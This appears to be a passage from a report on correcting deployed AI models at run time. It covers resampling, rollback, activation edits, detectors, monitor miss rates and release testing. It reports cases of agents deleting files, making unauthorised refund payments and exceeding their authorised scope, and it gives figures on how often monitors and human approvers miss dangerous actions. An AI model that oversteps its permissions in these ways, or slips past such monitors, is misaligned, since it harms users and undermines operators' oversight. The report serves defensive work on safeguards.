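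There is no public evidence that a major developer now edits activations to correct a deployed model, or that a commercial product uses activation capping or trained deletion commands. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI replaces a flagged chat reply with a new draft from the same model. But developers may use methods they do not disclose.

### Six questions for an operator

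An operator can narrow the choice by asking six questions in order, starting with those whose answers can rule out otherwise attractive methods.

| Question | What the answer decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator undo the harm? | If so, the agent can act and the operator can roll back. If not, a check must come before release. | Experiments on restored agents |
| Can a detector catch the failure before release? | If not, discarding outputs cannot help. The operator has to limit what the model may do or change its behaviour. | Arithmetic and experiments |
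| Does the model sometimes behave well on this input? | If so, resample. If not, add a diagnosis, go back further or change models. | Experiments |
| Is the fault occasional or persistent? | Correct an occasional fault case by case. For a persistent one, consider an activation edit and plan to retrain. | Mostly inference, for lack of fair comparisons |
| Can the operator access the internals? | If not, the choice is output-level recovery, prompting or routing. | Technical requirement |
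| How much delay is acceptable? | If little, check short blocks of text or edit activations. If more, compare complete drafts. | Measured speeds, though the choice is inference |

If the operator can neither undo the harm nor detect the failure in time, the model should not do the task unsupervised, because no correction discussed here makes up for both problems.

Sampling offline shows whether the model sometimes behaves well on a given input. If the operator draws 20 drafts and none is good, the true share of good drafts is probably below 14%, so resampling would need at least seven drafts on average to find one.

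A fault can persist in the model even when resampling corrects the output every time. The refund agent might overstep on 30% of all requests but usually get the second draft right. Resampling would protect customers, but the operator would still have a reason to fix the model, because otherwise they would keep paying for extra drafts and relying on the detector.

### Four cases

Suppose a shop's chat assistant insults a customer in one reply in a thousand. The shop can't take back an insult once the customer has read it, but a classifier can usually recognise one, and a second draft will probably be polite. The first correction is therefore to hold back each sentence until the classifier accepts it, and to delete and resample any that fail. If two resampled sentences also fail, the request is probably hard, so the system should send it to another model. If that model's reply fails too, the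 assistant should apologise and offer to connect the customer to a person. Experiments with external guards support checking and resampling, but the limit of two is a judgement. An always-on steering vector would be a poor choice because it would also alter the 999 polite replies.

Resampling is less useful for a chatbot that drifts during a long emotional conversation, because the conversation itself causes the drift. An operator with access to the weights could start with activation capping, using a floor measured in the user's language, though Lu and colleagues did not test this with live users. If that fails, or if the operator has no access to the weights, the operator can route later messages to a model that handles distress better, as OpenAI does. When to hand over depends on the user's condition, not on how many corrections have failed. If the user mentions suicide or seems to be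 losing touch with reality, the service should immediately direct them to crisis help and involve a trained person if it can.

If a coding agent deletes files in a sandbox, the harm is reversible as long as a snapshot contains them. The operator should pause the agent, save a record of its actions, and restore the files, running programs and conversation to the moment before the deletion. The restored agent also needs a note about what went wrong, because adding such a note made a large difference in the AgentRewind experiments. Claude Code's rewind would not recover files that the agent deleted with a shell command, so the operator needs version control or a snapshot of the whole sandbox. If the agent deletes the files again, the operator should restart it from a clean copy and keep the note. A person should take over if that also fails, or immediately if no snapshot contains the files or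 the agent has changed anything outside the sandbox.

When the refund agent is about to pay for twelve orders, software should hold the payment, compare the recipient, amount and order number with the customer's request, and reject any mismatch. After a mismatch, the agent gets one more attempt, with a message that names the failed check, since such messages helped much more than plain resampling in Dubey's tests. The fallback is to remove the agent's permission to pay and let it only prepare a draft. A person should decide after a second rejection, when the amount exceeds a set limit, or when the outcome of an earlier payment is unknown. A steering vector might make the agent more cautious in general, but no experiment shows that it would reliably stop a wrong payment.

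People asked to approve a model's actions often miss dangerous ones. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

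Anthropic has a stake in this result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose may be more careful. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for approval rarely and to show the reviewer exactly what looks wrong. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Counting the corrections

Resampling and rollback correct an output but leave the weights unchanged, so the model is just as likely to fail on the next similar request. An activation edit works only while it is applied. Sel, Keshava and colleagues found that even a model trained to backtrack can draft harmful text and depend on deleting it.

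Changing the model can remove the need for a run-time correction. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic found that Fable 5's underlying model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely fixed the problem at run time by adding instructions to its chat app, a temporary measure while it works on a training fix for future models.

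Successful corrections can hide a growing fault. Suppose a model update raises the share of bad drafts on every request from 5% to 30%. The operator allows up to five drafts and uses the earlier detector, which misses 10% of bad drafts and rejects 2% of good ones. About 99.8% of requests still receive an answer, so the service seems to be working normally, but the share of accepted outputs that are bad has risen from 0.5% to 4.2%.

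The share of first drafts that the detector rejects, r, reveals the change, since it rises from 6.4% to 28.4%. If m is the detector's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate, the operator can estimate the share of bad drafts as

$$p = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f} = \frac{0.284 - 0.02}{1 - 0.1 - 0.02} = 30\%$$

The estimate should use only first drafts, because later drafts come disproportionately from hard requests. It also assumes that the detector's error rates have not changed, so someone needs to regularly label a random sample of accepted and rejected drafts. The system should alert a person when r rises sharply, even if no customer has complained.

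The log should keep each discarded draft, the detector's score and version, the number of attempts and the final outcome. For activation capping, it should also record how many tokens triggered the edit and how far the edit moved their activations. Always-on steering has no triggers to count, so the operator has to run some requests without the edit and compare the results.

Discarded drafts can contain private or dangerous text, so the operator should restrict access to them and set a deletion date. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives. It records every time an employee views this traffic.

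Operators cannot rely entirely on the provider's records. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains how organisations can receive automatic alerts when the monitor flags an agent. But according to the developer documentation, these alerts are not a complete history, and an alert marked as paused does not prove the agent stopped.

### Tests before release

The operator should measure residual risk on hard prompts, such as known attacks and requests that have failed before, with the whole system switched on. A person or an independent judge should label the accepted outputs, since the system's own detector can't be used to find the failures it missed. Small tests leave the true failure rate uncertain. If none of 300 accepted outputs is bad, the true rate could still be about 1%. The auto mode classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions in Anthropic's first evaluation,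 but that evaluation included only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The choice of test cases can matter even more. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's later experiment, while Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios. The test should also let attackers retry. In one of Anthropic's evaluations of Fable 5, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it.

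Operators should test separately for false corrections on ordinary traffic. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees. If errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block at that rate. This is tolerable because the agent can try another approach, but it would not be if every block ended the session. A faster version of its classifier missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, so operators should always report both rates.

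The definition of a false correction also matters. For Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks something it was not meant to block. This excludes harmless requests that fall within the deliberate safety margin, even though users who make them also lose the better model's answer.

To find side effects, the operator should run the same ordinary tasks with and without the correction, in every language the product supports. For an activation edit, the operator should also count the inputs it made worse, because Braun (2026) found that steering vectors work on average but that their effects vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours. The operator should also set the strength of each vector separately. Ramp Labs, which built a public steering demonstration, chose its settings using one concept and found that they could make text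 about another incoherent.

Finally, the operator should test what happens when correction keeps failing. Testers can make the detector reject every draft, then confirm that the system stops at its limit, releases none of the rejected drafts and alerts a person. They should also disconnect the detector and check that the system blocks risky actions. For an agent, they should also test a snapshot that will not restore, a payment whose confirmation never arrives, and a reviewer who does not respond. In each case the agent should halt, keep its records and send no payment twice.
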